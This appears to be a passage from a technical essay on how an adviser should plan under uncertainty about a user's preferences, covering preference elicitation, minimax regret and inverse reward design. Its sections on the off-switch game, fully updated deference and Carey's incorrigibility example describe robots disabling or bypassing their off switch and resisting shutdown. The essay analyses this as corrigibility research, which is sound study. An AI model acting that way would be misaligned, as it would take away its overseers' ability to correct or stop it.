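On a million books, the gradient methods were faster only in the most demanding cases. With 500 sampled users and five books per question, they took between 1 and 3.1 seconds, compared with 17.6 seconds for a *greedy* method that adds one item to the question at a time. With 100 sampled users and two books per question, the greedy method took about 0.8 seconds, slightly less than the faster gradient method, while the slower one took 2.5 seconds. In a separate test with 200,000 books, the gradient methods' first questions were worth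 about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for other methods, and the results depended heavily on the starting point. For most catalogs, query iteration or a greedy search is a sensible first choice.

Users can find it hard to compare complete items, especially books they haven't read or films they haven't seen. Vendrov and colleagues therefore also adapted their method to ask about a few attributes at a time, such as comedy or drama, with everything else equal.

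### Asking for information instead of value

Some methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user, whether or not it helps with the decision. The usual measure is *expected information*, the average reduction in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals

*H*(answer) − Σₖ qₖ · *H*(answer | Uₖ),

where *H*(answer) is the entropy of the answer before the adviser hears it, and *H*(answer | Uₖ) is the entropy that would remain if the adviser knew that Uₖ was the user's utility function. If users answer accurately, the sum is zero, and the best yes-or-no question is one whose answers are equally likely.

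When every utility from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the side effect, the most informative question is whether its utility is above 0.5, which provides 1 bit. Asking whether it is above 0.7 provides only 0.88 bits. But in the choice between medicine and surgery without the blood test, the question at 0.5 is worth 0.025 and the one at 0.7 is worth 0.045. Vendrov and colleagues also object to information measures because often only a small part of the information about a user affects the recommendation.

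Choosing questions by expected information has an advantage over choosing them by value when no single answer can change the decision. If answers are wrong 40 percent of the time, the question that distinguishes utility 0.3 from 0.9 has no value by itself, but it provides about 0.03 bits. An adviser could therefore choose questions by value and use expected information when every value is zero, which is probably better than choosing at random.

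Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, use a related approach to learn how a client values different amounts of money. They keep a set of possible utility functions without assigning them probabilities. They find the amount where the gap between the highest and lowest possible utility is widest, then ask the client a question whose answer halves that gap.

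Suppose amounts range from $0, with a utility of 0, to $100,000, with a utility of 1. The client dislikes risk, so the utility curve flattens as the amount grows, and the adviser assumes that it is never more than four times as steep as a straight line between the ends. The range of possible utilities is then widest at $25,000, where it runs from 0.25 to 1. The midpoint is 0.625, so the adviser asks whether the client would prefer $25,000 for sure or a 62.5 percent chance of $100,000. If the client takes the sure amount, the utility of $25,000 is at least 0.625.

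Chen and colleagues prove that, under moderate conditions, repeating this process eventually identifies the client's utility function. In their tests, it narrowed the set of possible functions much faster than three earlier methods, including one that chose the sure amount at random. The method suits an automated financial adviser that will use the same utility function for many investment decisions, but for a single decision, some questions may concern amounts that do not affect the choice. It also does not provide the probabilities needed to calculate mean utilities, so Chen and colleagues select one representative function from those that remain.

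An adviser can also use expected information to choose questions in a conversation. A language model can propose questions in ordinary words and estimate how people with different preferences would answer them. A separate program can use those estimates to calculate the expected information of each question, choose one, and update the distribution after the reply. This avoids relying on the language model to update its own beliefs, which the models in the flight-booking experiments did poorly without special training. If the adviser also has a decision tree, the program can use the same estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is a better guide when the user has a particular decision to make.

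## When more will be learned about the user before the last choice

The mean-utility rule assumes that the adviser will learn nothing more about the user's preferences before the last decision. The adviser can still ask questions before the plan begins, updating the means and solving the tree again after each answer. The assumption fails when the plan itself will reveal something about the user's preferences, as when a patient can try a medicine before deciding whether to stay on it.

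### A month's trial of the medicine

In the choice between medicine and surgery, the side effect has utility 0.3 or 0.9 with equal probability, and surgery has utility 0.7. Suppose the user can take the medicine for a month, find out how much they mind the side effect, and then either continue or have surgery. The trial lowers the utility of every later outcome by 0.05.

An adviser who uses fixed means writes 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 at every leaf where the user stays on the medicine, whatever the trial has shown. An adviser who allows for updating writes a different number after each result:

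| Result of the trial | Medicine, fixed mean | Medicine, updated mean | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| User minds the side effect a lot | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| User minds it little | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

If the adviser keeps the means fixed, surgery looks better after either result. The trial then seems to be worth 0.65, less than the 0.70 from immediate surgery, so the adviser rejects the trial. If the adviser updates the means, the user has surgery after one result and stays on the medicine after the other. The trial is then worth 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.75, so the adviser should recommend it.

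Planning with updated means is a simple case of *fully Bayesian planning*, which keeps a joint distribution over utilities, events and future evidence, and allows for later updating. If the user took the trial anyway, both advisers would learn the result and recommend the right treatment. The adviser with fixed means makes its mistake before the trial, when it plans as if nobody would use the result.

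The trial can be worthwhile even if it isn't perfectly reliable. If the user's impression after a month is right with probability *a*, a good impression raises the side effect's mean utility to 0.3 + 0.6*a*. Following the impression has a mean utility of 0.5 + 0.3*a* before subtracting the utility lost to the trial, so the trial is better than immediate surgery when *a* is above five sixths.

The adviser can also limit the possible benefit without modeling the trial at all. Immediate surgery is always available, so the best plan is worth at least 0.70. With full knowledge of the user's utilities the average would be 0.80, and no plan can exceed that. If *V* is the value of the best plan that includes learning, then

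max Σₖ qₖ · EUₖ(*s*) ≤ *V* ≤ Σₖ qₖ · max EUₖ(*s*),

where both maximums are over the strategies that ignore new evidence about the user. The gap between the two limits is the expected loss, here 0.10, so a trial that costs more can never be worthwhile. When the expected loss is tiny, the adviser can use fixed means safely even if the user will learn a great deal along the way.

### Using a different mean at each leaf

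A small change to the original derivation repairs the rule. Let P(*o* | *s*, *k*) be the probability that strategy *s* leads to outcome *o* for a user with utility function Uₖ. This probability may now depend on *k*, so we cannot move it outside the sum over utility functions. Bayes' theorem lets us regroup the terms instead:

EEU(*s*) = Σₖ Σₒ qₖ · P(*o* | *s*, *k*) · Uₖ(*o*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *s*) · [Σₖ P(*k* | *o*, *s*) · Uₖ(*o*)].

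The bracket is again a mean utility, but only over the users who would end up at that outcome. In a decision tree, the adviser finds it in four steps:

1. Start at the root with the current distribution over utility functions.
2. At each chance node, average the probability of every branch over the distribution at that point, and update the distribution along each branch by Bayes' theorem.
3. At each leaf, write the outcome's mean utility under the distribution that applies there.
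4. Solve the tree by expectimax as usual.

The adviser's choices don't change the distribution, because they depend only on evidence already on the path. Each leaf therefore has a single mean, whichever strategy leads to it. But the adviser should treat a choice by the user as a chance node and learn from it, since the user may act on preferences the adviser doesn't know.

The repair makes the tree larger, because the tree needs a branch for every observation that could change the distribution. Two leaves that describe the same outcome can then have different means. Ten yes-or-no observations about the user can lead to 1,024 different distributions. The adviser also can no longer calculate one set of means and reuse it in other trees.

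### When utilities and events share a cause

The same correction is needed when something affects both a user's preferences and what happens to them, even if the adviser makes only one decision and observes nothing first. Suppose a medicine has a side effect. For half of users, the side effect has probability 0.8 and utility 0.2. For the other half, it has probability 0.2 and utility 0.8. Anyone who avoids it is healthy, with utility 1.

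Half of users have a 0.8 chance of the side effect and give it a utility of 0.2, so the medicine is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 to them. The other half have a 0.2 chance of the side effect and give it a utility of 0.8, so the medicine is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.96 to them. The average is 0.66, so the adviser should recommend surgery, which is worth 0.70. If the adviser instead combined the average chance of the side effect (0.5) with its average utility (0.5), the medicine would appear to be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the adviser would wrongly recommend it.

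The separate averages don't reflect that the people most likely to get the side effect also mind it most. These people make up 80 percent of the users who get it, so its mean utility at that leaf is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The correct value is therefore 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.66. The error of 0.09 is the covariance between the probability of the side effect and the loss of utility it causes.

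An adviser with survey data can avoid this error by averaging the utilities of patients who got the side effect from this medicine, rather than of all patients. If the adviser can observe the shared cause, such as age, they need only use the probabilities and mean utilities for the user's age group. A free test that distinguished the two kinds of user would do even better. Half would have surgery, worth 0.70, and half would take the medicine, worth 0.96, for an average of 0.83.

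### Questions that are useful only in a series

An adviser who expects to ask several questions faces another planning problem, because the value of one question can depend on the next. Boutilier illustrates this with an example that has seven outcomes and seven decisions. The first six outcomes form a ring. The user's utilities are between 0.9 and 1 for two neighboring outcomes in the ring and between 0 and 0.1 for the other four. The six possible pairs are equally likely. The seventh outcome is a safe option with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

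Six of the decisions each lead to one pair of neighboring outcomes, with a 50 percent chance of either outcome. The seventh guarantees the safe option. Within each range, all utilities are equally likely, so high utilities average 0.95, low ones average 0.05, and the safe option averages 0.75. At the start, each risky decision has a mean utility of 0.35, so the adviser would choose the safe one.

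Suppose the adviser asks whether the utility of outcome 6 is at least 0.9, and the user correctly answers yes. Two pairs remain possible, outcomes 5 and 6 or outcomes 6 and 1. Choosing the right pair is worth 0.95, and choosing the wrong one is still worth 0.5 because outcome 6 is in both. The average is 0.725, which is less than the safe option's 0.75. If the user answers no, the best risky decision is worth only 0.5. The safe option is best after either answer, so the question has no value by itself.

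Changing the split point does not help. If the user answers yes to a stricter question, say at 0.99, the estimate for outcome 6 rises, but the expected utility of the best risky decision always stays below 0.75. However, if the user answers yes at 0.9, a second question about outcome 5 identifies the pair and raises expected utility to 0.95. If the user answers no, it takes two more questions to identify the pair.

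We can find the value of the whole series by working backward. If each question costs 0.02 and the answers are accurate, the values are:

| Pairs still possible | Decide now | Ask the best question first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Two neighboring pairs | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Four pairs in a row | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| All six | 0.75 | 0.897 |

The user answers two questions with probability 1/3 and three with probability 2/3, an average of 2.67. Asking these questions is better than taking the safe option immediately if each question lowers the user's utility by less than 0.075.

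Boutilier concludes that a planner that looks one question ahead would ask nothing and recommend the safe option, which is true if the planner stops when no question is worth asking. The algorithm of Chajewska and colleagues instead stops when the expected loss is low enough. Here the loss is 0.20, ten times their tighter threshold, so the algorithm would keep going, but it would have no basis for choosing a question because every question's value is zero.

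Choosing the question with the most expected information can sometimes break such ties, but it can work poorly in this problem. Asking whether the safe option's utility is above 0.75 provides 1 bit, because the answers are equally likely, but it doesn't help identify the right pair. Asking whether outcome 6's utility is at least 0.9 provides only 0.92 bits, but all of that information is about the pair. The adviser should therefore measure information about which decision is best, rather than about the utilities.

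*Preference elicitation* is the usual name for finding out what someone wants by asking. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) cites a proof that planning one step ahead can be arbitrarily worse than planning several steps ahead. It still plans only one step ahead, because longer plans are hard to compute. If an adviser can ask about each of 108 outcomes at ten split points, there are 1,080 possible questions with two answers each. Looking two questions ahead means examining about 4.7 million combinations of questions and answers, and looking three ahead means about 10 billion.

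### Planning a whole interview

Boutilier treated the interview as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the decision maker sees only evidence about the current state, not the state itself as in an ordinary Markov decision process, and so has to act on a probability distribution over the possible states. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The adviser can either ask a question, which carries a penalty and updates the distribution, or make a final decision, which ends the process.

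If *P* is the current distribution and *P*ᵣ is the distribution after answer *r*, the best achievable value *V*(*P*) is the larger of

- the expected utility of the best decision now, and
- the highest value, over all questions, of −cost + γ · Σᵣ P(*r*) · *V*(*P*ᵣ).

Here γ is again the discount factor. The equation determines both which question to ask and when to stop asking. The adviser stops as soon as making a final decision is at least as good as asking any further question. The probabilities of *r* and the updated distributions account for mistaken answers.

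The backward calculation for the seven outcomes solved this equation for four distributions, with no discounting. In general, there are infinitely many distributions and split points, so the adviser has to approximate *V*. Boutilier fitted a quadratic function for each type of question and improved it by repeatedly applying the equation to random distributions. His program did most of the computation before interacting with any user, then took only a few hundredths of a second to choose each question.

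On the computers of 2002, the advance work took about 3.3 hours for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, using 160,000 updates. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each update took 0.57 seconds, so 240,000 updates would take about 38 hours. Today's computers are far faster, but describing every possible distribution is still difficult. In the four-outcome problem, the program's estimates differed from what the equation required by about 2.5 percent of the utility scale, but the program still often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. Boutilier attributed this to the rough approximation.

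For large problems, Braziunas and Boutilier later went back to choosing one question at a time, because the best policy for a series of questions was too hard to compute. Benabbou and Perny's *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* gives a method that needs no distribution over utility functions. It solves the decision tree backward, asking the user questions along the way until the largest possible regret at each decision is small enough.

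### An error in averaging over mixtures

Part of the problem may come from a formula that Boutilier used for mixtures. He wanted to calculate values only for single components, so he stated that the value of asking a question under a mixture is the weighted average of its values under the components.

The proof replaces the best value *V* for the updated mixture with the weighted average of *V* for its components. This is correct for a final decision, whose expected utility is an average over utility functions. It is generally wrong for a question, because the adviser must choose what to do next without knowing which component is right. *V* is *convex*, meaning that its value for a mixture is at most this weighted average, so the formula gives only an upper bound.

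In the choice between medicine and surgery, suppose the adviser must ask one free question about an irrelevant outcome and then decide. The answer changes nothing, so surgery is still best and the true value is 0.7. The formula instead averages the best values under the two components, 0.7 and 0.9, and gives 0.8.

In the seven-outcome problem, an adviser who knew the right pair could achieve 0.95. The formula therefore gives every question a value of 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, including a useless one about the safe option. The true value of asking the useful question first is 0.897, compared with 0.877 for asking the useless one first and then continuing with the best series. An adviser using the formula does keep asking, but cannot use it to tell a good question from a bad one.

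These errors would tend to produce too many questions, some of them pointless. Both faults appeared in the experiments, although the quadratic approximation could also have caused them. A correct program updates the whole mixture after each possible answer and then finds the best next action for that mixture. Averaging over components still gives a quick upper limit on the value of asking a question. If that limit is below the value of the best immediate decision, the adviser can safely stop asking.

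### The off-switch game

Whether a machine should let a person overrule it also depends on whether it expects to learn more about that person's preferences. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a robot with an off switch should not simply plan on the mean reward, because a person's decision to press the switch is evidence about what they want.

In their game, a robot has an action in mind but is unsure how useful it would be to a human. It can take the action immediately, without giving the human a chance to switch it off. It can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

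Suppose the action has utility 0.4 with probability 0.75 and −0.6 with probability 0.25, so its mean utility is 0.15. If the human knows which is true and stops the action when it would do harm, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, so the robot should wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

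A robot that plans with fixed means may correctly predict that the human will allow the action 75 percent of the time, but it still values the action at 0.15 when the human allows it. Waiting then appears to be worth only 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 0.11, so the robot bypasses the switch. This is the same mistake as rejecting the medicine trial.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.30 − 0.45*e*, so the robot should still wait if the human is wrong less than a third of the time. But if the robot is certain that the action has utility 0.4, any chance of a mistake is a reason not to wait. Sometimes that is reasonable. The researchers give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

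For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive a formula for the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility *U*, and its slope π′ measures how strongly the human responds to utility. A correction occurs when the human overrules the option the robot would have chosen alone. Waiting is better when the benefit of the human's information exceeds the loss that corrections would cause if they were random.

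With a perfectly rational human and a mean utility of 0.1, the advantage of waiting over acting alone is about 0.040 when the standard deviation is 0.2, and about 0.0004 when it is 0.05. In the second case, a small drawback to waiting, such as a short delay, could make the robot act alone. The proof that waiting is never worse assumes that asking the human has no such drawback.

Giving the robot more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes it wait more often but also makes it less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and that exaggerating the uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the robot estimates the human's utilities from a signal about their preferences. It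 also finds that the robot must be uncertain to preserve its off switch when the human is imperfectly rational.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's choice is the only source of information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

In the example, waiting is worth 0.255 if the human is wrong 10 percent of the time. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch and learn the action's true utility by studying people's behavior, which reduces utility by 0.02. It would then act only when the action was useful, so this option is worth 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. Because 0.28 is more than 0.255, the uncertain robot would still seek information but would no longer leave the decision to the human.

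This is the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to the research program of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The argument is that a robot defers because people know something useful that it doesn't, but a sufficiently capable robot could learn most of this by other means. If some uncertainty could never be resolved, the robot still wouldn't defer, because it would then act on the mean utility function as if it were the known one. A robot that foresaw this could have a reason to resist being switched off even before it finished learning.

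Making human behavior uninformative to the robot would reduce what it learns by watching people, but it would not solve the problem, because the robot would also have less reason to trust their decision to switch it off.

The argument does not show that such a robot would do harm. If its distribution and its model of people are right, disabling the switch in the example is better for the human too (0.28 versus 0.255). People want an off switch largely because the distribution or the model might be wrong, and in that case further learning may not correct the robot. Uncertainty could still be useful if the robot has much left to learn, because the robot would accept corrections while it learns, giving its designers time to find mistakes.

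Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* what can happen when the model is wrong. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. The human knows which case applies. With probability 0.1, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot values the risky action at 54 in the cases where it is worth −50.

The faulty robot is uncertain which case applies, but it prefers the risky action in both, so no instruction can change its choice. The disasters this causes happen 5 percent of the time and contribute −2.5 to the average. Since the human can gain at most 2, the average is negative whatever instructions they give. An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot values continuing more than stopping.

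If the designers instead force the robot to obey the switch, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down a robot that disobeys. This gives a utility of 1 in the 90 percent of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey also tests rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a robot without the error shut itself down. A reward equal to the robot's expected utility from continuing fails if avoiding the switch brings even a slight benefit.

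A robot can be impossible to correct even when it gives the true goal a positive probability. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes. At one point, the only good next move for shape A is to put a block at the side, while for shape B it is equally good to put a block at the side or on top.

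If the robot assumes that the person ignores it, it expects them to add a block at the side with probability 1 if they want shape A and 1/2 if they want shape B. When the person makes this move, the robot raises the probability of A from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* was 0.25, it rises only to 0.4, so the robot adds a block on top and completes B. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have considered B even more likely. A person who wants A therefore has no move that stops the robot from completing B if it starts more than two-thirds sure of B.

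The robot can solve this by assuming that people choose moves partly to show what they want. Someone who wanted B could show this by placing a block on top, so a block at the side signals A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning resolves the uncertainty in one step for a certain class of problems. They also argue that it makes the robot easier to correct even if its model of the person is inaccurate. Earlier researchers, however, warned that such a robot may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether people are trying to communicate.

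### Assistance games

The block-building problem is an *assistance game*, in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The assistant can learn from everything the human does, including answers, corrections and ordinary work. Once we specify how the human behaves under each possible reward function, the assistant's task becomes a POMDP like Boutilier's interview, except that the assistant can also act in the world before, between or after questions.

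*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this framework to conversations. It describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language and assigns penalties to reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong help, so an assistant can compare the penalty for asking with the risk of guessing. In the tests, the assistant's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user, since a real assistant's model would also be imperfect.

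Finding the best way for both players to act can be extremely hard. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ (about 30 billion) pairs of policies. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated games in which the assistant sees the human's action and, after responding, the shared reward. They give efficient learning methods for both players that together earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus a loss per round that shrinks toward zero over many rounds. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in general unless RP = NP, which would mean that a wide class of apparently hard problems have fast randomized algorithms.

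This limit applies to the worst case, so a practical program may do better on a particular problem. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The person can see the house plan but the assistant cannot. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Each correct block change earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

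Their program extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching possible future moves. A neural network predicts the person's next action and the probability of each block type at each location. During the search, the program simulates both players' actions and updates these predictions from the simulated history. It then averages the reward of each step over the possible plans, given that history. These averages are conditional means, like those that corrected the decision tree.

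At one location, a stone block is right with probability 0.6, and the reward is 1 for a right block and −1 for a wrong one. Placing the block immediately has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the person's next move will show whether stone is right, the assistant can wait and place the block only if it is, for an expected reward of 0.6 before any penalty for delay. If the assistant planned with fixed means, its plan would include no benefit from waiting.

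The researchers first tested the program with simulated people who did not always finish the house:

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version using PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learns which actions earn rewards without a separate step for predicting the plan. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build very little. In a separate test, the full AssistanceZero program built about 25 percent of the house, but a version without memory of earlier actions contributed nothing useful.

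Laidlaw and colleagues then trained the assistant with a more realistic model of people, which combined planning with imitation of human players. When tested with people simulated by this model, the assistant reduced the number of building actions they took from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced it only to 241. Sixteen real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when building alone.

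The assistant also learned from corrections: when a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed others like them. This shows that planning with updated beliefs can work in a problem far too large to solve exactly. However, the comparison with imitation does not isolate the effect of updating, because the two assistants also differed in their training data and methods. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as its training examples, so its prior was reasonably accurate. The experiment therefore did not test whether people could correct an assistant that had learned the wrong prior, which is when they would most need to correct it.

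## When the average is not what should be maximized

An adviser can do well on average and still fail some users badly. Suppose a user has one of two utility functions. Under the first, which has probability 0.9, option A is worth 0.9. Under the second, A is worth 0. Option B is worth 0.75 under both. A has the higher mean, but one user in ten would get nothing from it. Researchers have proposed several rules that guard against such results:

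| What the adviser compares | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 0.81 | 0.75 | A |
| Lowest utility | 0 | 0.75 | B |
| Fifth percentile | 0 | 0.75 | B |
| Fifteenth percentile | 0.90 | 0.75 | A |
| Average of the worst 20 percent | 0.45 | 0.75 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.15 | B |

All these rules still average over ordinary chance events, such as whether an operation succeeds. They differ from the mean-utility rule only in how they treat uncertainty about the user.

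### Minimax regret

An option's *regret* under a utility function is how far it falls short of the best choice. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, rather than averaging the regrets as expected loss does. A could fall short of B by 0.75, but B could fall short of A by only 0.15, so the rule selects B. It uses no probabilities, so it would still select B if the second utility function had a probability of one in a million.

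Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, calculate regret from an upper and a lower limit on each utility. For every pair of strategies *s* and *s′*, their program finds the most a user could lose by choosing *s* instead of *s′*. It gives each outcome its upper limit if *s′* makes it more likely than *s* does, and its lower limit otherwise. In the choice between medicine and surgery, suppose the side effect's utility is between 0.3 and 0.9. The largest regret is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for medicine and 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for surgery, so the adviser should recommend surgery. If the user's answer to a question raises the lower limit to 0.6, medicine's largest regret falls to 0.1, and the adviser should recommend medicine instead.

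With only two strategies and separate limits on each utility, minimax regret gives the same choice as planning on the midpoints of the limits. Moving the utilities from their midpoints to their limits can shift the difference between the strategies' expected utilities equally far in either direction, so the strategy that is better at the midpoints has the smaller maximum regret. In this case, minimax regret is no more cautious than planning on mean utilities with a symmetric prior. It selects B over A because it gives the two utility functions equal weight, as if they were equally likely.

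With three or more options, an option the adviser would never choose can change the recommendation. Suppose X is worth 0.9 under one utility function and 0.5 under another, and Y is worth 0.6 under both. The largest regret is 0.1 for X and 0.3 for Y, so the rule selects X. Now add Z, worth 0 under the first function and 1 under the second. The largest regrets become 0.5 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0.9 for Z, so the rule switches to Y.

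In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) acknowledge this weakness but defend the rule because limits on utilities are usually easier to obtain than a reasonable prior, and they provide a guarantee. Companies that used automated purchasing tools had objected to recommendations that were good only on average, because they wanted a firm limit on how much money they might be wasting.

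The guarantee can become tight after enough questions. Boutilier and colleagues simulated car rental customers whose utility functions had 150 parameters. Their best method asked about the parameter with the widest range among those for the recommended car and the rival that could cause the most regret. The largest possible regret began at about 18 percent of the best car's utility, fell below 2 percent after 80 questions, and was almost zero after 160. The simulated customers always answered accurately, which the guarantee requires. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, adapted the approach so that most questions concern only a few features of an outcome.

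Wang and Boutilier combine the guarantee with a prior, which they use only to choose questions, so a poor prior might lead to extra questions but could not invalidate the guarantee. In a simulated auction with 27 possible decisions, the largest possible regret averaged less than 0.1 after 20 questions, and the actual loss was below 0.1 after five. Choosing each question by its least helpful answer led to an average loss of 0.3. That method stopped after at most five questions because every remaining question had at least one answer that would not reduce the largest regret.

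In *Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization*, Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues (2020) plan the questions and the final recommendation together. They tested this on data from Los Angeles, where policy-makers must balance fairness against efficiency when allocating scarce housing to homeless people. Their method did better than earlier ones in simulations. But they also prove that the problem is NP-hard even with only two options to recommend, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

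Newer work has not settled on one approach. Chen and colleagues' 2026 method for learning how clients value money still relies on a set of possible utility functions without assigning them probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) plan on the mean reward instead of guarding against the worst case.

### Percentiles and tail averages

A planner that maximizes the fifth percentile looks for the strategy with the highest value *y* such that the user's expected utility is at least *y* with 95 percent probability. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that *y* is a high-confidence lower bound on how well the strategy will do. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that some versions of this problem are easy to solve and others extremely hard. Mannor's slides on the same research, *Decision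 Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty* (2007), explain that uncertain rewards alone can make the problem NP-hard, but that Gaussian rewards allow an efficient solution. With Gaussian rewards, the fifth percentile of a strategy's value is its mean minus 1.645 standard deviations.

The adviser now needs to know how utilities are correlated. The earlier drug causes nausea or insomnia, each with a utility of 0.2 or 0.8. Its mean value is 0.5 however the two utilities are correlated. If the same people hate both side effects, the fifth percentile of its value is 0.2, but if everyone hates one and tolerates the other, the fifth percentile is 0.5. The prenatal study was too small to estimate such correlations reliably.

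Using the Gaussian formula on other distributions can produce absurd advice. An option worth 0.5 or 1 with equal probability has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the formula gives it 0.34. A planner using the formula would therefore prefer a guaranteed 0.5, although the uncertain option is never worth less.

Percentiles also ignore how bad the results beyond them are. In the opening example, the fifteenth percentile of A is 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if the second utility function made A a catastrophe. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, instead use the average of the worst results, or *conditional value at risk*. If *X* is a strategy's value and *t* is the share of results that count as the worst, this average is

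max over σ of [σ − E(max(0, σ − *X*)) / *t*].

For A with *t* = 0.2, the best σ is 0.9, which gives 0.9 − 0.09/0.2 = 0.45. The formula turns the search for the best policy into a linear program, which a laptop can solve in a few hundred seconds for problems with thousands of states.

Brown and colleagues maximize a weighted average, λ times the mean plus (1 − λ) times the tail average. When λ = 1, this is the mean-utility rule. If the tail is the worst 5 percent, A scores 0.81λ and B scores 0.75, so the rule chooses A only when λ is above about 0.93.

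In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts. Letting a machine age had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one. The policy with the best mean never replaced anything. The policy with the best average over the worst 1 percent of cases always replaced parts at the last of four stages and sometimes did so earlier. Policies between these two greatly improved the average over the worst cases while reducing the overall mean only slightly.

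The test shows what a planner can gain and lose by being cautious, but it cannot show that users are better off with the cautious policy. Brown and colleagues evaluated the policies under the same distribution they had used to choose them, so by definition no policy could have a higher mean than the one that maximizes it. They also warn against ignoring the mean entirely, since an autonomous car that did so might never merge onto a busy highway.

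### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use cautious planning for robots whose designers have forgotten something. A designer writes a reward function with a particular training environment in mind. The robot treats this function as evidence of what the designer wants, and assumes that

P(written function | true rewards) ∝ e^(β*V*),

where *V* is the true reward that a robot following the written function would expect to earn in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. If the training environment contains grass and dirt but no lava, the true reward for crossing lava has no effect on *V*. The written function then provides no evidence about lava, even if it assigns lava a number.

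Suppose a robot can cross lava or take a detour. The reward for crossing is equally likely to be −10 or 10, and the reward for the detour is −1. A robot that plans on mean rewards will cross, because the mean reward for crossing is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning on the mean discards the uncertainty their method represents. They instead sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across those samples.

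In grid worlds, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written function literally. But the experiment changed two things at once, since the robot both inferred a distribution and planned cautiously. Comparing it with a robot that planned on the mean of the same distribution would have tested the caution better. The researchers also acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold.

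A more accurate prior could sometimes make the special rule unnecessary. A designer who believes surprises are more often harmful than helpful can put this belief into the prior. For example, if unfamiliar terrain is harmless with probability 0.8 and has a reward of −10 with probability 0.2, its mean reward is −2, and a robot that plans on the mean takes the detour.

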